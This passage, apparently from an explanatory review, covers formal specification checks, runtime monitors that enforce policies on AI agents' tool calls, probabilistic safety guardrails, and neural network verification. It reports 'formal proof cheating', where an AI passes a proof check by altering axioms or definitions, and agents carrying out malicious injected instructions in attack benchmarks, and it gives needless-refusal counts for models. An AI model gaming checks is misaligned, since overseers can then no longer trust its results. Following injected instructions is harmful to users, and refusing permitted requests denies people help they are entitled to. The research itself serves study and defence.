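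Documentation can replace some of these questions. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), had language models turn descriptions of functions into postconditions, which are conditions that a function's output must satisfy. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects, the postconditions exposed 64 bugs, or about one in eight by Lahiri's count. In one, a geometry library's method for reversing a line lost numerical precision, and GPT-4 wrote several postconditions that the faulty method violated.

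The researchers knew the code was at fault because its developers had already fixed it. When a postcondition conflicts with a new program, at least one of them is wrong, and someone has to find out which. A postcondition also can't reveal that a program violates a requirement the documentation never mentions.

### Seeing everything a policy permits

TiCoder presents one case at a time, but a cloud administrator who already has a formal policy needs to know everything it allows. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, cite data leaks at Dow Jones and Verizon in which the systems followed their access policies, but the policies differed from what the administrators believed they had written.

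In one example, a musician wants to publish some songs and lyrics. Her policy first allows everyone to read every file, then denies everyone access to every file except the songs in one folder and the text files in another. Together, the two rules do what she wants, but this is hard to see.

Their tool, PolicySummarizer, works it out in three steps:

1. It converts the policy into an automaton that accepts exactly the file names the policy allows, and extracts a pattern that describes them. For the musician's policy, this pattern is over 4,000 characters long.
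2. A language model shortens the pattern, in this case to one line that names the two folders.
3. The tool counts the file names, up to a fixed length, that match both patterns and divides by the number that match at least one. If the ratio is below a threshold the user has set, she gets the long pattern instead.

The third step is necessary because, across 546 Amazon policies, the model's short pattern was exactly right 497 times but had almost nothing in common with the true one 27 times. The threshold also matters, since a summary that scores 0.99 could omit the one folder that leaks. Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring a perfect score for high-assurance reviews.

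Forty-one graduate students and software engineers took part in a test of PolicySummarizer. On the hardest sub-task, participants compared two policies and listed the files that had become inaccessible. The policies looked different but allowed the same files, so the correct answer was "none". With the raw policies, 39% of participants answered correctly, compared with 93% with PolicySummarizer.

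Everyone saw the raw policies first, so practice could explain some of the gain. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have raised the figure to about 70%. The study used only two scenarios, and an ordinary solver could have proved the two policies equivalent. But the gain is large, and it comes from showing people the consequences of a specification in a form they can judge.

Asking a language model to explain the policy would be simpler, but an expert who approves a fluent explanation may be approving something other than the formula. Vatsa and colleagues tested this approach on 587 policies. A model explained each policy in English, rebuilt the policy from its own explanation, and then explained the rebuilt version. For models trained to reason at length, the two explanations were 91–96% similar, but the rebuilt policy was equivalent to the original in 36% to 94% of cases,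 depending on the model. When the models had to decide whether a policy allowed particular requests, half of which it did allow, they were right only 59–68% of the time.

### Checks that work without the expert

**Round-trip checking** compares formulas instead of explanations. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) starts with a legal rule in English. A language model translates the rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and the new English into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, a model labels one of the three translations as faulty and redoes it, up to three times.

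They applied this to 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 from its wildlife code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The formulas matched for 45–67% of the rules before repair and 79–95% afterwards. Much of that rise did not come from better formalisation. When Claude did all the work on the traffic rules, about three-quarters of the repairs left the first formula unchanged and altered only the English back-translation or the second formula.

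Passing the check is some evidence of faithfulness. A separate model compared each original rule with its back-translation and found serious drift in about 16% of the rules that passed. Serious drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among the rules that failed. One of the researchers judged 25 formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts, and found 13 of the 14 that passed to be faithful, but also 8 of the 11 that failed. If the verdicts carried no information, a gap at least that large in favor of the formulas that passed would still appear about one time in five.

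The method doesn't use the original sentence after the first translation, so it can't catch an omission that both formulas share. Suppose a model formalises "escalate promptly when a patient may be in serious danger" and drops "may be". The back-translation then reads "when a patient is in serious danger", the second formula matches the first, and the rule passes. Amrollahi and colleagues also found that the repairs often failed on exceptions. The back-translation turned a clause that suspends a duty into a positive statement, and the second formula then reversed the clause's meaning.

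**Vacuity checks** test whether a property holds trivially. If a mistake in the world model means that "danger" is never true, the triage formula holds whatever the assistant does. An engineer can detect this by having the verifier search for a run in which danger occurs. She can also replace "escalate" with something impossible and rerun the proof. If the formula still holds, escalation played no part in the result.

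A vacuity check on the shared-elements function would flag a program that always returns an empty list, because no x is ever in the result. It would pass a program that wrongly returns only the first shared element. It would also pass a triage formula with a badly chosen danger threshold, as long as some patients exceed it.

**Learned equivalence checkers** are trained models that estimate whether a formula matches its source text. They are meant to catch mistranslations that a solver's answer can miss. For example, a solver that reports only whether a condition can be met gives the same answer for "the price is above 5" and "the price is below 5". *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) collected 950 machine translations of logic problems that ran properly and gave the expected answer. Of these, 260 (27%) were not equivalent to the reference formula. The sample left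 out translations that failed to run, so this is not an error rate for all translations.

Singh and colleagues trained a language model on examples for which a solver had already checked equivalence in both directions. Some of the examples were reference formulas with a small deliberate error, such as a reversed comparison. The trained model sees only the problem and the candidate formula. Given one equivalent and one non-equivalent candidate chosen at random, it scores the equivalent one higher 96% of the time. The solver's answer alone does no better than chance, because it is the same for both candidates. On a smaller set, they reported 58% for round-trip translation and 95% for their own model, although they had implemented the rival method themselves.

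The checker outputs a score, and some wrong formulas will score well. Its training labels also record agreement with a reference formula that somebody wrote. If the reference omits something the expert wanted, the checker learns to give high scores to formulas with the same omission. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a reference may not fully capture what the source intended.

### Mathematics, where the intent is clearest

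Mathematical statements have little of the vagueness and disagreement that make professional standards hard to formalise, and mathematicians seldom dispute what a conjecture means. Amrollahi and colleagues note that a mathematical author usually works on one theorem at a time and can compare the formal statement with the informal one by eye. Any mismatch that remains under these conditions is an error in translating the informal statement into the formal one.

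Translating a statement into a formal language can still change its meaning by accident. In Lean, a proof assistant that many mathematicians use, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The textbook rule that x − y = 0 implies x = y is therefore false for natural numbers in Lean, with x = 3 and y = 5 as a counterexample. Someone who copies the rule without changing the type of number has written a false claim, and a proof that assumes it can establish anything.

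A wrong connective can do more harm. The twin prime conjecture, which mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century, holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. Here it is with two slightly different statements:

| Statement: for every n there is a p such that … | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| p > n, and p and p + 2 are both prime | The conjecture |
| if p > n, then p and p + 2 are both prime | Trivial: choose p = 0 |
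| p > n, and p or p + 2 is prime | Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes |

In the "if" version, choosing p = 0 leaves nothing to prove, because 0 is never greater than n. This is the same mistake as in the shared-elements specification, where an "if" also let an empty case satisfy it. A proof assistant would correctly accept a one-line proof, because the proof is valid for the statement as written.

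A vacuity check catches the "if" version. If an engineer replaces "p and p + 2 are both prime" with "0 = 1", the statement is still provable, which shows that it doesn't depend on primes. The "or" version passes the same check because it does depend on primes. Only someone who knows the conjecture would notice that the proof establishes a different result, one known for over two thousand years.

A reader can spot these errors because the statements are short. But research mathematics builds on long chains of definitions, and an error in one of them can change the meaning of a theorem that looks correct as worded. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure, "formal proof cheating", in which an AI system meets the formal criteria for a proof by altering the axioms or definitions. Engineers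 can prevent this by keeping the statement and its definitions in files the system cannot edit, and by listing the axioms the finished proof uses. These measures do not help if the person who wrote the statement got it wrong, and training that rewards accepted proofs would then reinforce any shortcut the mistake allows.

### Does the specification exist?

Every method so far assumes that the user has an intention to compare with the formula. Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at the formal-methods consultancy Galois, doubts that users have one for most systems. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, he describes asking clients whether a specification should allow some behaviour. They haven't thought about that situation, and when he explains that allowing it would mean permitting something else as well, they don't know about that either.

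Dodds accepts that good specifications exist for compilers, cryptographic libraries, microkernels and many parsers. These specifications are mathematically simple, apply at a clear boundary between the system and everything else, and change little when the system does. Their users also agree on them. He argues that verifying such a system is expensive but that engineers know how to do it. For a web browser or a word processor, he sees reason to believe that nobody can write a precise and coherent specification.

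His main evidence is the PDF file format, which should be an easy case because it has a well-maintained standard and a huge number of example files. Galois spent several years formalising the format for DARPA, the US defence research agency, working with the association that maintains the standard, and built a new language to do it. Some files clearly conformed to the standard and others were clearly malicious, but the team could not say whether the majority were good or bad.

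Dodds traces this to a commercial incentive. When a file will not open, people blame the program that reads it, so every PDF reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does it differently. Galois's final specification neither matched what real readers do nor established what they ought to do.

Dodds's argument is more credible because it goes against the commercial interest of his employer, Galois, which sells formal verification. But the PDF project supports a narrower conclusion than the title of his article. A committee could adopt a strict, coherent definition of a valid PDF tomorrow, though it would have to reject files that people open every day, and few companies would want to sell a reader that obeyed it. People disagree about what a valid PDF is, as the triage clinicians disagreed about the threshold for danger. In the conversations with clients, however, the intention itself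 is missing, so asking a client may create an intention instead of recovering one.

Partial specifications avoid much of this. Wayne argues in his newsletter Computer Things that even one test can be a specification. If a test requires the maximum of [1, 3, 2] to be 3, probably nobody will dispute the requirement. Dodds agrees that tests are limited but immediately useful specifications. He also praises the Rust programming language, whose compiler checks that a program will not cause memory errors, whatever else the program does. Lahiri recommends starting with a few tests where a request is most ambiguous, and moving to full specifications only where the need for reliability justifies the effort.

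The hospital could do the same. Its clinicians may never agree on a threshold for danger, but they could probably agree that the assistant must never remove a patient from the queue without a doctor's approval. They can check that rule against a few cases, and an engineer can then try to prove that the assistant follows it. The proof would not show whether the assistant's clinical judgement is sound.

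People easily forget such limits. When Galois verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library, it published a page of 30 or 40 caveats on what the proofs mean. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* describes how caveats tend to disappear inside a client's organisation. The engineers pass on simplified results with simplified caveats, the chief technology officer hears only the results, and the publicity team announces that the system has no bugs. Nobody has lied, but a few months later the client finds a serious bug and wants to know why the proof did not prevent it.

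## What is guaranteed when written policies are enforced on AI agents?

Language-model agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "cancel this reservation" or "refund this order". A company usually writes its policy into the agent's prompt and relies on the model to follow it. Runtime enforcement adds a separate program, called a monitor, that checks each tool call against a formal version of the policy before the call takes effect.

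With a monitor, engineers don't have to prove anything about the language model, only about the monitor, which is a much smaller program with exact rules. The model may misread the policy or follow a malicious instruction hidden in a document, but its tool calls still have to pass the monitor's check.

### A refund rule, from sentence to decision

τ²-bench is a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Under its retail policy, a refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card in the customer's profile. Suppose a customer paid by credit card and the agent proposes to refund her through PayPal.

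Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, enforce this policy with a monitor called FORGE. They translate it into Datalog, a language whose rules derive new facts from known ones. A simplified version of the refund rule is:

`Deny(a) :- Return(a), RefundTo(a, d), PaidWith(a, m), d ≠ m, not ProfileGiftCard(a, d)`

The sign ":-" means "if", and the commas mean "and". The monitor must deny action *a* if it is a return, the money would go to *d*, the customer paid with *m*, *d* is not *m*, and *d* is not a gift card in her profile. The decision takes four steps:

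1. The monitor intercepts the call before it reaches the refund software.
2. It collects the relevant facts. The call itself names PayPal, and an earlier database lookup shows that she paid by credit card.
3. It derives everything that follows from the facts and the rules. A denial overrides a permission, and if the rules give neither, a default chosen by the operator applies.
4. It blocks the call and tells the agent why, so the agent can propose the credit card instead.

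In Palumbo and colleagues' tests, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

The result depends on the facts available to the monitor. If the agent never looked up the order, there is no PaidWith fact, so the rule's conditions are not all met and it does not deny the refund. FORGE's retail policy covers this case with a second rule, which blocks changes to any order whose details the agent has not read. Another system, LeanGuard, treats missing data as an error, and any error leads to a denial.

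Engineers can write the same rule in other languages. In Cedar, Amazon's authorisation language, it would be a "forbid" statement with conditions on the request. In Lean, it would be a definition that a computer can run and prove theorems about. For an SMT solver, it would be a set of constraints, and the solver could search for a refund that the policy allows even though the money goes somewhere else.

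Someone still has to translate the written policy into formal rules, and today a language model usually writes the first draft. Palumbo and colleagues state that this translation has no formal guarantee. They recommend checking that every written requirement has a formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the text.

FORGE and LeanGuard separately formalise τ²-bench's policies, but they treat the customer's consent differently. FORGE's airline policy accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even one about a different reservation, so a customer's "yes" to a change of flight can count as consent to a later cancellation. LeanGuard accepts a confirmation only for the exact action the customer saw, and only once. Both monitors enforce their own version of "the customer must confirm", but a customer would probably recognise only LeanGuard's as what she meant.

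### What each system proves

FORGE guarantees that an action never takes place if the policy implies its denial, provided two assumptions hold. The first, complete mediation, is that every relevant action passes through the monitor. The second, faithful observation, is that the facts supplied to the monitor are accurate and complete. Palumbo and colleagues argue for the guarantee from the system's design and do not give a machine-checked proof. Faithful observation can fail even if nobody enters a wrong fact. For example, if a tool starts several tasks at once, the monitor may check an action before it has recorded everything that led to it.

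**LeanGuard.** Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, prove more about the monitor itself. Their policies contain permits, requirements and forbids, and the monitor allows a call in context *c* exactly when

(some permit holds in *c*) ∧ (every requirement holds in *c*) ∧ (no forbid holds in *c*) ∧ (no error occurred)

Rules can refer to the past. ONCE means that something happened earlier, PREVIOUS means that a condition held at the last relevant event, and SINCE means that a condition has held since some event. Each can be restricted to a single order or customer, and to a time limit. Code for such rules is easy to get wrong, so Sankar and colleagues define the rules' meaning separately, in temporal logic, and prove in Lean that the monitor's result always matches that definition.

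This theorem rules out one kind of failure, in which the policy forbids a call but a bug in the monitor lets it through. It applies to every policy in the language, including mistaken ones. It also takes the record of the customer's consent as given. In the experiments, a language model produced that record from the conversation, and the proof does not cover that step.

**The "Verification Sandwich".** *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) concentrates on translating written policies into formal rules. The software first uses the descriptions of the agent's tools to build a schema of the actions and data that a rule may mention. A language model then drafts rules in Cedar, and two kinds of critic review them. A deterministic program finds syntax errors, references to things missing from the schema, contradictions between rules, and rules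 that can never have an effect. A language model judges whether the rules match the written policy. The drafting and review repeat until the draft passes.

Only the first critic gives certainty, but it would still pass a refund rule that named the wrong payment method. Cedar's evaluation algorithm is formally verified, so the monitor will apply that rule exactly as written, including the error.

| | What the system establishes | What it assumes | Who checks the rules against the text |
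|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | Actions that the policy denies do not run | Every relevant action reaches the monitor; the facts are accurate | The policy's author |
| LeanGuard | As FORGE, with a machine-checked proof that decisions match the rules' defined meaning | As FORGE, plus accurate consent records | Human reviewers |
| Verification Sandwich | The rules fit the schema and do not contradict one another | The tool descriptions are accurate | A language model |

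### What the developers measured

Both teams used τ²-bench to measure whether agents remain useful under a monitor, which the proofs do not show. Palumbo and colleagues used three large models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and ran each task four times, for 1,968 trials each with and without the monitor. Sankar and colleagues used five smaller Qwen models and ran each task once per model. The table gives the share of tasks completed, with monitors that explain their denials.

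| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE, airline | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| FORGE, retail | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| LeanGuard, airline | 68.8% | 71.2% |
| LeanGuard, retail | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| LeanGuard, telecom | 73.3% | 75.8% |

Denying a call can help an agent correct a mistake before it becomes permanent. FORGE blocked at least one call in about a tenth of its trials, even though the agents had the written policy in their prompts, and most of those trials still succeeded. The results for retail go in opposite directions, but the models and the formal rules both differed. One LeanGuard rule, which lets an agent modify each order only once, is stricter than the written policy and contributed to 158 of LeanGuard's 1,702 denials.

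Task success also depends on whether the agent gets an explanation when a call is blocked. Across all its tasks, LeanGuard reduced success from 72.7% to 68.9% when it reported only that the call had not run. When it included an explanation, success was 70.9%, which is not a statistically significant drop from 72.7%.

Sankar and colleagues report that agents without a monitor carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, while agents under LeanGuard carried out none. They acknowledge that the zero follows from the design, because the same rules decide which calls run and which count as violations. A less circular measure used a language model to judge the conversations against the written policy, and it found violations in 9.7% of episodes without the monitor and 6.5% with it.

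The judge wrongly flagged 18 activations of a roaming service because it lacked the record showing that the customer was abroad. But an audit of the 88 episodes it flagged under LeanGuard also found real gaps. In some, the agent handed the customer to a human too early, which the written policy forbids but the Lean policy does not cover. In others, the consent record was wrong; one approval left out the customer's spending limit.

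FORGE's Datalog policies clearly omit a rule in τ²-bench's written policies, which tell agents to make only one tool call at a time. The benchmark does not score this rule either. Under the monitor, agents broke it in 34% of the airline turns in which they called any tool. An auditor who read only the monitor's log would find no violation of this rule.

FORGE and LeanGuard were also tested on agents that encountered malicious instructions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, FORGE reduced the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. On another benchmark, DTap, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5% because the agents had permission only to read data and could not make bookings or trades. In telecom, where ordinary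 tasks rarely change any data, successful attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% with no drop in ordinary tasks completed.

The Cedar results are harder to interpret. An earlier research team had written 88 safety rules for an agent that works with medical records and coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues used their software to translate all 88 into a Cedar policy, and added technical constraints that a language model copied from the earlier team's code. They then applied the policy to recordings of agents at work. It blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to write to a record during an ordinary task.

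The high rate may be evidence that the rules cover more of the written policy, as Mondl and colleagues argue, since the two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before writing. But a policy that blocked every write would have scored 259 out of 259. The recorded agents also had no chance to comply after a denial, and the study did not measure whether they could still do their jobs. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers switch off protections that are too strict.

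### When a rule mentions harm

The refund rule uses facts that a database can supply. Other policies forbid "actionable instructions to cause harm" or require an agent to protect someone's privacy, and no database records whether those terms apply. Several systems have a language model decide this and then use logic to combine its answers. The model's judgments are learned predicates, like the robot's test for whether a woman on the floor is responsive.

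FORGE allows this inside a Datalog rule. In one example, a personal assistant may tell a user's manager when the user is free, but not why he is busy at other times. A language model checks each reply for reasons. The monitor blocked the first draft because it mentioned a doctor's appointment and dinner with the user's parents. The second draft gave only times. Palumbo and colleagues describe this kind of check as inherently probabilistic. If the model overlooks a reason, the monitor sends the reply even though the Datalog rule has worked as written.

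Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, keep the model's uncertainty instead of forcing a yes or no. For each predicate, their system asks a language model whether it is true of a request and a draft answer. It then compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "True" and "False":

p = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

ProbLog, a logic language that works with probabilities, combines these numbers. Suppose someone asks how to blow up a balloon and the draft answer refuses. The model assigns a probability of 0.867 to the answer being a refusal and 0.621 to the context being benign. A needless refusal requires both, so ProbLog multiplies the two probabilities and gets about 0.54. This exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the system has the model answer the question.

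Multiplying the two scores treats them as independent, although they come from the same model reading the same text. The result is also close to the threshold. If the model had scored the benign context at 0.57, the product would have been 0.49 and the refusal would have stood. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are uncalibrated, so predicates scored at 0.6 need not be true 60% of the time.

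The system was tested on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones, some of which sound dangerous. All four methods in the table used Phi-3, a small model from 2024, and a different language model judged the answers.

| Method | Safe requests refused or needlessly limited | Unsafe requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 of 250 | 44 of 200 |
| Policy in the prompt | 83 of 250 | 0 of 200 |
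| Second look by a model acting as judge | 13 of 250 | 12 of 200 |
| PL-Guard | 36 of 250 | 1 of 200 |

Putting the policy in the prompt prevented every harmful answer but limited a third of the safe ones. The judge made the fewest errors overall. PL-Guard allowed 11 fewer harmful answers than the judge but caused 23 more needless refusals, so on this mix of requests it is the better choice only if a harmful answer is more than about twice as bad as a needless refusal.

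More detailed rules helped up to a point. PL-Guard gave four harmful answers with four predicates and one with 16. Increasing the number of predicates to 24 made no further difference.

Separating the predicates from the logic lets engineers find out which part failed. In one XSTest case, a user asks how to get another person's official record. The model scored the predicate "the request is harmful" at only 0.06, and the logic correctly derived a low risk from that score. Chatterji and colleagues propose adding predicates for other people's records and for the user's authority to see them. They also note that the final answer, which referred the user to the responsible government office, was arguably safe.

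XSTest consists of single requests. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) addresses policies with exceptions, counts and conditions that depend on a long conversation. The system turns a policy into a Python program that sends narrow questions to a cheap language model and combines the answers. During development, other models search for cases where the program departs from the policy, a stronger model labels those cases, and the system revises the program.

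One of Mazza and Levi's four test tasks concerns escalation in conversations where the evidence is spread over several turns. Across the tasks, they report that their method is the most accurate in most combinations of task and model, with a larger advantage for weaker models. They also report that its verdicts vary less between runs than those of models that reason at length. They say they gave up formal guarantees to handle policies that no solver accepts. The policy is therefore enforced as the stronger model interprets it, including any mistakes in that interpretation.

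### Fifty missed emergencies under a proved rule

A calculation with the triage assistant shows how much a learned predicate can matter. Suppose the assistant reads a million messages, of which 0.5% describe real emergencies. A classifier that flags emergencies misses 1% of the real ones and wrongly flags 2% of the other messages. An engineer has proved that the assistant escalates every flagged message.

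The classifier misses 50 of the 5,000 emergencies and wrongly flags 19,900 of the other 995,000 messages. The assistant therefore escalates 24,850 cases, and only about one in five is an emergency. The theorem still holds, because it covers the step from flag to escalation and every error occurs before that step.

Logic can trade one type of error for another. Suppose the hospital adds a second classifier that has the same error rates and errs independently of the first.

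| The assistant escalates if … | Missed emergencies | Needless escalations |
|---|---|---|
| the single classifier flags the message | 50 | 19,900 |
| either classifier flags it | about 0.5 | about 39,400 |
| both classifiers flag it | about 100 | about 400 |

An engineer can prove the escalation rule for every row, so the proof gives no reason for choosing one over another. The triage clinicians disagreed about that choice. The independence assumption is also optimistic, as it was for the car's sensors, because two models trained on similar records tend to miss the same unusual patients.

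The 1% figure can only come from data. If a classifier catches all of 300 randomly chosen emergencies, the hospital can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such cases. If 0.5% of messages are emergencies, clinicians would have to label about 60,000 messages to find 300. The estimate applies to patients like those in the sample, so it may no longer hold when a new illness arrives or the hospital starts serving a different population. It is possible to prove some properties of the classifier itself, but they are narrower than whether a patient is in danger.

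### Advice, omissions and sequences

All these monitors work best on single actions with definite effects, such as a refund, a cancellation or a change to a medical record. But an assistant can also do harm with words alone. In LeanGuard's tests on DTap, 289 attacks succeeded even though the monitor allowed no call that changed anything, and in 158 of them it allowed no calls at all. The harm was in the text of the answers, such as a misreported bill, a manipulated diagnosis or a recommendation that ignored an allergy. If the triage assistant wrongly tells a patient to go home, a monitor that checks only tool calls won't detect the mistake.

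A hospital could treat each message as an action, as FORGE does with the personal assistant's replies. It would then need a predicate for bad medical advice, which a language model would have to evaluate.

A monitor that can only block actions can prevent a forbidden refund, but it cannot make an assistant page a doctor. An assistant that proposes no actions never breaks a rule that such a monitor can enforce. Engineers can sometimes enforce a duty by making it a condition of a later action. In one of FORGE's case studies, a programming agent cannot publish its code until a security scanner has passed every recent edit. This works because the agent has to publish to finish its task. A triage assistant that has overlooked a patient may have no later action to block, so the hospital needs a timer that pages the doctor automatically.

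Blocking an action can also leave something necessary undone. The 253 runs that the Cedar policy stopped were ordinary tasks in a simulated hospital. In a real hospital, a blocked order could leave a patient without medicine.

Actions that are harmless one at a time can add up to something the policy forbids. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to email an outside address, but not to email information from the file to that address. FORGE can express this restriction because it records which earlier events may have influenced each action, and LeanGuard's rules can also refer to earlier events. Cedar evaluates each request on its own, and Mondl and colleagues list the order of actions as future work.

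Even when a policy language can express a rule, the monitor enforces it only if someone has written it into the formal policy. τ²-bench's telecom policy limits how much extra data a customer may buy in total. LeanGuard's language could count earlier purchases, but its Lean policy omitted the limit, so the monitor checked each purchase but not the total.

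## What can be proved about the neural network itself?

The proof about the triage assistant began only after a classifier, which would usually be a neural network, had flagged a message, so it did not cover the classifier's mistakes. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so engineers can also try to prove things about it directly. This is hard because the network's inputs and outputs are numbers, such as pixel brightness, while the hospital's instruction is about patients in danger.

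### How a verifier bounds a network's outputs

Each artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and passes the total through a simple function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network verifier takes a region of inputs and calculates limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed for any input in that region.

This network has one input, x, and two ReLU neurons:

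h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the network changes its label if y exceeds 0.6. An engineer wants to prove that the label never changes.

The crudest method tracks each neuron's range separately. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5, so y could be as high as 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. This bound is above 0.6, so the method can't prove that y stays within that limit. The bound is too high because it combines h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0, which cannot happen together. When h₁ is 1, x must be 1, so h₂ is 0.5.

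A better method keeps x in the calculation. Over this region h₁ never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2. Since h₂ is never below 0 or below x − 0.5, it is also never below a quarter of x − 0.5. Therefore

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2 × ¼(x − 0.5) = 0.75

The x's cancel, so the limit holds everywhere in the region, but it is still too high.

The last step splits the region at x = 0, where the first neuron switches on. To the left, both neurons give 0, so y is 0. To the right, h₁ is exactly x, and using half of x − 0.5 as the lower limit for h₂ gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. So y cannot exceed 0.5 in either part, which proves the property. The limit is exact, because y equals 0.5 when x is 0.5.

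The strongest current tools combine these steps. α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, calculates linear bounds, adjusts choices such as the quarter above to make the bounds as tight as possible, and splits cases when the bounds are still too loose. Every split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases, so verifiers rely on tight bounds to avoid most of the splitting.

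### What the tools handled in 2026

The property that verifiers check most often is local robustness. It says that an image x must get the same label as a chosen image x* whenever the distance between them is at most ε:

d(x*, x) ≤ ε → f(x*) = f(x)

With ε = 1/255, every pixel may become one step lighter or darker on the usual scale of 256 levels.

An older set of properties comes from ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advice. One of the ten properties requires the score for "no turn needed" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Experts can write such properties because they understand what distance and speed mean, whereas a single pixel has no such meaning. The properties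 cover only the advice at one moment, and whether the aircraft avoid a collision also depends on what the pilots do.

Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition. In 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the regular track. Its results on five benchmarks show how much depends on the kind of network:

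| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Verification tools have become much faster since the first checks on ACAS Xu, which took from seconds to days and sometimes never finished. Three tools can now settle all 186 checks within a limit of about two minutes each. VGG16 shows that a large network need not be hard to verify. Transformers, the design behind language models, are harder. Those in the benchmark have only two or three layers, and the researchers who built it simplified them to make verification possible, yet the winning tool left more than a third of the questions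 unanswered. Language models are much larger, with billions of parameters. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Another tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 transformer properties. But the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly returned "proved" every time might go unnoticed there. ACT was penalized for ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. It also includes networks with hidden counterexamples to catch tools that report false proofs.

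An AI model largely built the runner-up, Vibecheck. Its developers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It received no penalties in the regular track, which is good evidence that it is reliable, but only from a finite set of tests. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the tool's own code.

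### Robust labels and stop signs

A network is robust if its label stays the same when an image changes slightly, even if that label is wrong. For example, a network that labels every image "stop sign" is perfectly robust, because no change to any pixel alters its answer.

A carmaker can rule out that trick by proving robustness only for images that the network labels correctly. If it does so for 10,000 photographs of stop signs, the theorem covers those photographs and their near copies. A new photograph, taken from a different angle and with snow on the sign, will differ from all of them by far more than one step per pixel. Making ε much larger does not solve this, because the region would eventually include images changed so much that they no longer show a stop sign, and their label should change.

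Larger regions also make it harder to train a good network. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. With ε = 2/255, one network labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, and a verifier could prove the label robust for 66.0%. The same design trained for ε = 8/255 labelled 57.2% correctly, and the label could be proved robust for 35.5%.

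High accuracy on ordinary test images cannot replace a robustness proof either. One of the traffic-sign networks in the table labels over 96% of German test images correctly, but no tool proved robustness for any image on any of the benchmark's three networks.

### Recognising the question "Are you a robot?"

Text is harder to verify than images because there is no obvious way to define a small change to a sentence. "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a rabbit?" differ by a few letters, but only the first calls for a chatbot to disclose that it is not human. The safeNLP benchmark is an attempt to address this problem. It was motivated by an EU requirement that chatbots make this disclosure when asked, and by concern about medical chatbots that give harmful advice.

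The designers first take a sentence that the network should recognise, such as one asking whether the user is talking to a machine. They generate variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words and by having a language model paraphrase it. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns each variant into 30 numbers, which serve as the coordinates of a point. The designers then draw the smallest box that contains all the points, and the verifier tries to prove that a small network assigns the correct class to every point in the box.

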